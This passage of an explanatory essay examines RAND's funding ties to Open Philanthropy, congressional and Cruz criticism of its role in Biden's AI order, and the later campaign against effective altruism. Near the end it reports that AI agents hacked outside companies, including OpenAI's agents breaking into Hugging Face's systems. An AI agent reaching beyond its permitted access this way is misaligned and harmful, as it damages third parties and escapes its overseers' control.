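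This is an encouraging sign for RAND's independence. Mouton and colleagues thank Alstott for overseeing the portfolio that included their study, and Matheny for emphasising the importance of such research, but they published a result that undercut what Alstott had told the Senate. RAND led a newsletter with it (*Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). They also cited a critic of the field, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who had told Politico that people could find such information with Google. The final report came out a month after Politico's article on RAND, when burying an inconvenient result would have been especially risky, but the researchers had designed the experiment well before then.

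This single study is evidence about whether RAND slanted an answer, but it can't show whether RAND would have chosen the question without its donors. Three of the four experts thanked for peer reviews or detailed feedback held full or adjunct posts at RAND. According to the funding note, the money came from "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations." The note does not name the supporters, so a senator who read the report could not have learned from it whether Open Philanthropy was one of them.

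## How was the story used in Washington, and were the claims accurate?

Journalists first connected Congress to the RAND story through a letter about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee sent the letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on December 14, 2023. Biden's order had given NIST much of the work on testing AI models, and the agency was setting up an AI Safety Institute that could pay outside researchers. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a warning about RAND. In January VentureBeat wrote that Congress was concerned about a potential research partnership between NIST and RAND.

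The six lawmakers had a broader complaint. They wanted NIST to award its money openly and to hold AI safety researchers to the standards of other federally funded science. They wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about its basic definitions. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would choose whom to fund. RAND appears only in a footnote that cites one report. Neither the press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), nor Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* mentions RAND.

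Some of the criticism could fairly apply to RAND, which mostly chose people with RAND positions to review its biological attack study. But it also applies to AI companies that test their own models. The lawmakers wrote a day or two before Bordelon's article on RAND came out, so they were not reacting to it, although they may have read his October reporting.

The six lawmakers were also not trying to stop the institute. Two months later, three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for another $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens's office. NIST told Wired that it would respond to the lawmakers "through the appropriate channels," according to a copy of the article on AIPressRoom. It is unclear whether NIST ever funded RAND's work on AI safety.

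The institute had a more direct link to Matheny's circle through Paul Christiano, who had been a trustee at Anthropic alongside Matheny. In March 2024 The Daily Beast reported that Christiano was in line for a job at the institute and described him as predicting a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In a social media post reproduced in the article, that estimate is conditional on AI first reaching human-level intelligence.

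### Cruz's letter to Matheny

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. He cited RAND's funding in support of a much larger accusation. He wrote that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked, in the name of fighting misinformation. Cruz argued that officials were now using AI safety to control what Americans could see and share, and that RAND had helped with both efforts. He repeatedly called Vice President Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic candidate, the "AI Czar," and wrote that leaders of the organisations involved were funding her campaign.

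His evidence on censorship came from RAND's other work. The Department of Homeland Security had hired RAND in 2021 to study which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information, and in 2022 to draw up a research agenda for countering it. A 2023 RAND report discussed tracking false claims in virtual worlds. In April 2024, two RAND researchers suggested that Congress consider basic requirements for content moderation.

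Opponents of government involvement in moderation have reason to object to that last proposal. But none of this work shows that RAND got anyone's posts removed, and the moderation paper came out more than five months after Biden signed the order. Cruz cited Alstott's six recommendations, none of which concerns misinformation.

Section 4 of the order asked officials to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content, but it gave them no power to take down what people write. Cruz's link between safety tests and speech relied partly on remarks about disinformation that Harris made at a summit in Britain three days after Biden signed the order.

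Cruz also argued that the order protected powerful AI companies from competition. The order's reporting threshold exempted small developers, so the rules applied to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. A newcomer would have had to report once it crossed the threshold, but a company that could pay for such a training run could also afford the paperwork. Cruz's argument would be more persuasive against expensive licensing or mandatory outside inspections, which the order didn't impose.

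He gave RAND two weeks to provide documents and written answers. His requests included:

- a detailed account of RAND's role in drafting the order
- the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it or advised federal officials about it before publication
- the names of people RAND had hired from the federal government since October 30, 2023
- the names of people who had also received pay for their RAND work from another organisation since Biden took office
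- every federal grant or contract since then related to AI or misinformation

The request about outside pay could have revealed whether donors were directly paying people who worked at RAND. The request about grants and contracts covered only federal money, so it did not cover Open Philanthropy's gifts. Cruz also invited whistleblowers to contact his office. He could not subpoena RAND on his own because Democrats then controlled the committee. He became chairman in January 2025. It is unclear whether RAND replied.

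### What Cruz got wrong about the money

Cruz's figure of $16 million is right for the AI gifts of 2023, but he was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In OpenAI's case the money went the other way, with Open Philanthropy reportedly giving the company $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

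There was, however, a real conflict of interest. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. He kept his stake until 2025, so he owned part of an AI company while his philanthropy was paying for AI policy work at RAND. He then transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity. He no longer profits from it personally, but his charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

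Cruz's description could also become more accurate. Semafor calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for a new wave of Silicon Valley donations. If that happens, executives at an AI company could provide much more of the money for groups that advise the government on AI regulation.

Cruz also wrote as if Matheny still sat on Anthropic's trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. Cruz's footnote cites Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, which was correct at the time, but VentureBeat had reported the departure in January 2024. Cruz's point would have been sound if he had described Matheny as a former member.

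### Matheny's record after Biden

By September 2025 the executive order was no longer in force, and a Fox News headline instead called Matheny a potential "major force" against Trump's AI plans. The headline also included the word "Doomsayer." But Matheny held no government office, and RAND got most of its revenue from federal agencies, so Trump's officials had more power over RAND's budget than he had over their policies. RAND could still influence policy through its research and the people it trained, as it had under Biden.

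In November 2025 the Washington Examiner published articles on the wider network, covering the Horizon Institute's fellows and a media fellowship funded by technology donors. In April 2026 it used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to describe how Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House.

Under that arrangement, Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, but if the reimbursements covered Buchanan's full pay, taxpayers rather than the donor paid for his work at the White House.

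The Examiner's suggestion that Anthropic benefited is weaker. Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025, after Biden had left office, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Anthropic's support for the policy doesn't show that it had obtained it, and many people with no connection to effective altruism also wanted to keep the chips from China's military.

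Buchanan told the Examiner that he had spent his career trying to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2024, Cruz argued in letters to federal agencies that people hired this way could shape policy for their organisations' funders. That is a reasonable concern about the law, and it applies under either president. The Examiner's headline said documents showed how a nonprofit "shaped Biden-era AI policy," but the records described in the article concern a hire and his pay. The Examiner also cautions that ties to CSET do not prove its donors dictated anyone's views.

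### The administration turns on effective altruism

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI through a network he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex." Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

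Trump's officials made effective altruism a regular target in September 2026. AI agents had recently hacked outside companies, and several leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology dystopian. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to force the military into submission. The slogan was part of a wider social media campaign, which *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

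The attacks had moved from RAND to Anthropic. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House, and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the network's builders. He also linked the movement to abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect Amodei to those causes.

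The memo exaggerates Amodei's role. Forlini traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. Amodei denies belonging to the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. But Scribner cites Time reporting that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

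Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Trump's own AI team had moved towards oversight in May. That makes it hard to blame support for oversight on one movement. By September, Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax."

Sacks is right that a small group of donors has paid for much of the advocacy, but that doesn't mean they created the public's fears. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign against effective altruism began. Years of donor-funded warnings may have contributed to that figure. But the hacking incidents were real, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown after them.

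### Does the movement oppose the AI industry or belong to it?

Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, made the most detailed case that effective altruists were organising against AI development. Writing in the Stanford Review, a student publication, he noted that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to Obernolte's. Five days after the bills were introduced, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits that Wang linked to effective altruism helped with the letter.

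Wang shows that many of these people knew one another or shared funders, but some of his links are slight, such as one organiser's account on an effective altruist forum and a talk the same man gave in 2016. The campaign money is also weak evidence of a plan. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so company totals come from employees and political committees. Lieu and Obernolte had both signed the February 2024 request for more money for NIST's safety institute, well before the 2025–26 donations that Wang cites. Obernolte was also not an uncritical ally of the field, since he had signed the House letter criticising the quality of AI safety research.

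Other critics think effective altruists are too friendly to AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) writes in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism to justify their wealth and power. Scharpf (2026) makes a similar accusation in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said much the same to VentureBeat in January 2024, though Cohere competes with Anthropic and OpenAI.

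Both accusations can be partly true, even though they seem contradictory. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and also funded people who wanted the government to regulate AI. An effective altruist might join an AI company to make its models safer while supporting rules that would slow every company down. Critics making either accusation can find real examples, but they are wrong when they assume the whole movement has one plan. The conflict of interest also depends on the policy. An investor in Anthropic might gain from a rule that burdens its competitors, but would probably lose from a ban on the models it sells.

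Defenders of the policy work say that officials did not need effective altruists to tell them AI was dangerous. Mark Beall, who helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told VentureBeat that the Defense Department had invested heavily in AI safety and that anyone who thought officials were "being duped" was wrong. His company took no philanthropic money, but it sold AI training and testing to the government, which gave him a commercial reason to stress the risks. Even so, if officials were independently worried about AI, that would help explain why they listened to RAND.

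AI companies also have political connections of their own. According to Wang, Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a political group that supplies most of the money for a political action committee. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) identifies Dean Ball as the main drafter of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan and lists him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) introduces the same watchdog's tracker of people who moved between the Biden administration and the industry. Ball's later job does not prove that he wrote the plan for OpenAI's benefit, nor do Matheny's ties to Open Philanthropy prove that he advised Biden's staff on its behalf.
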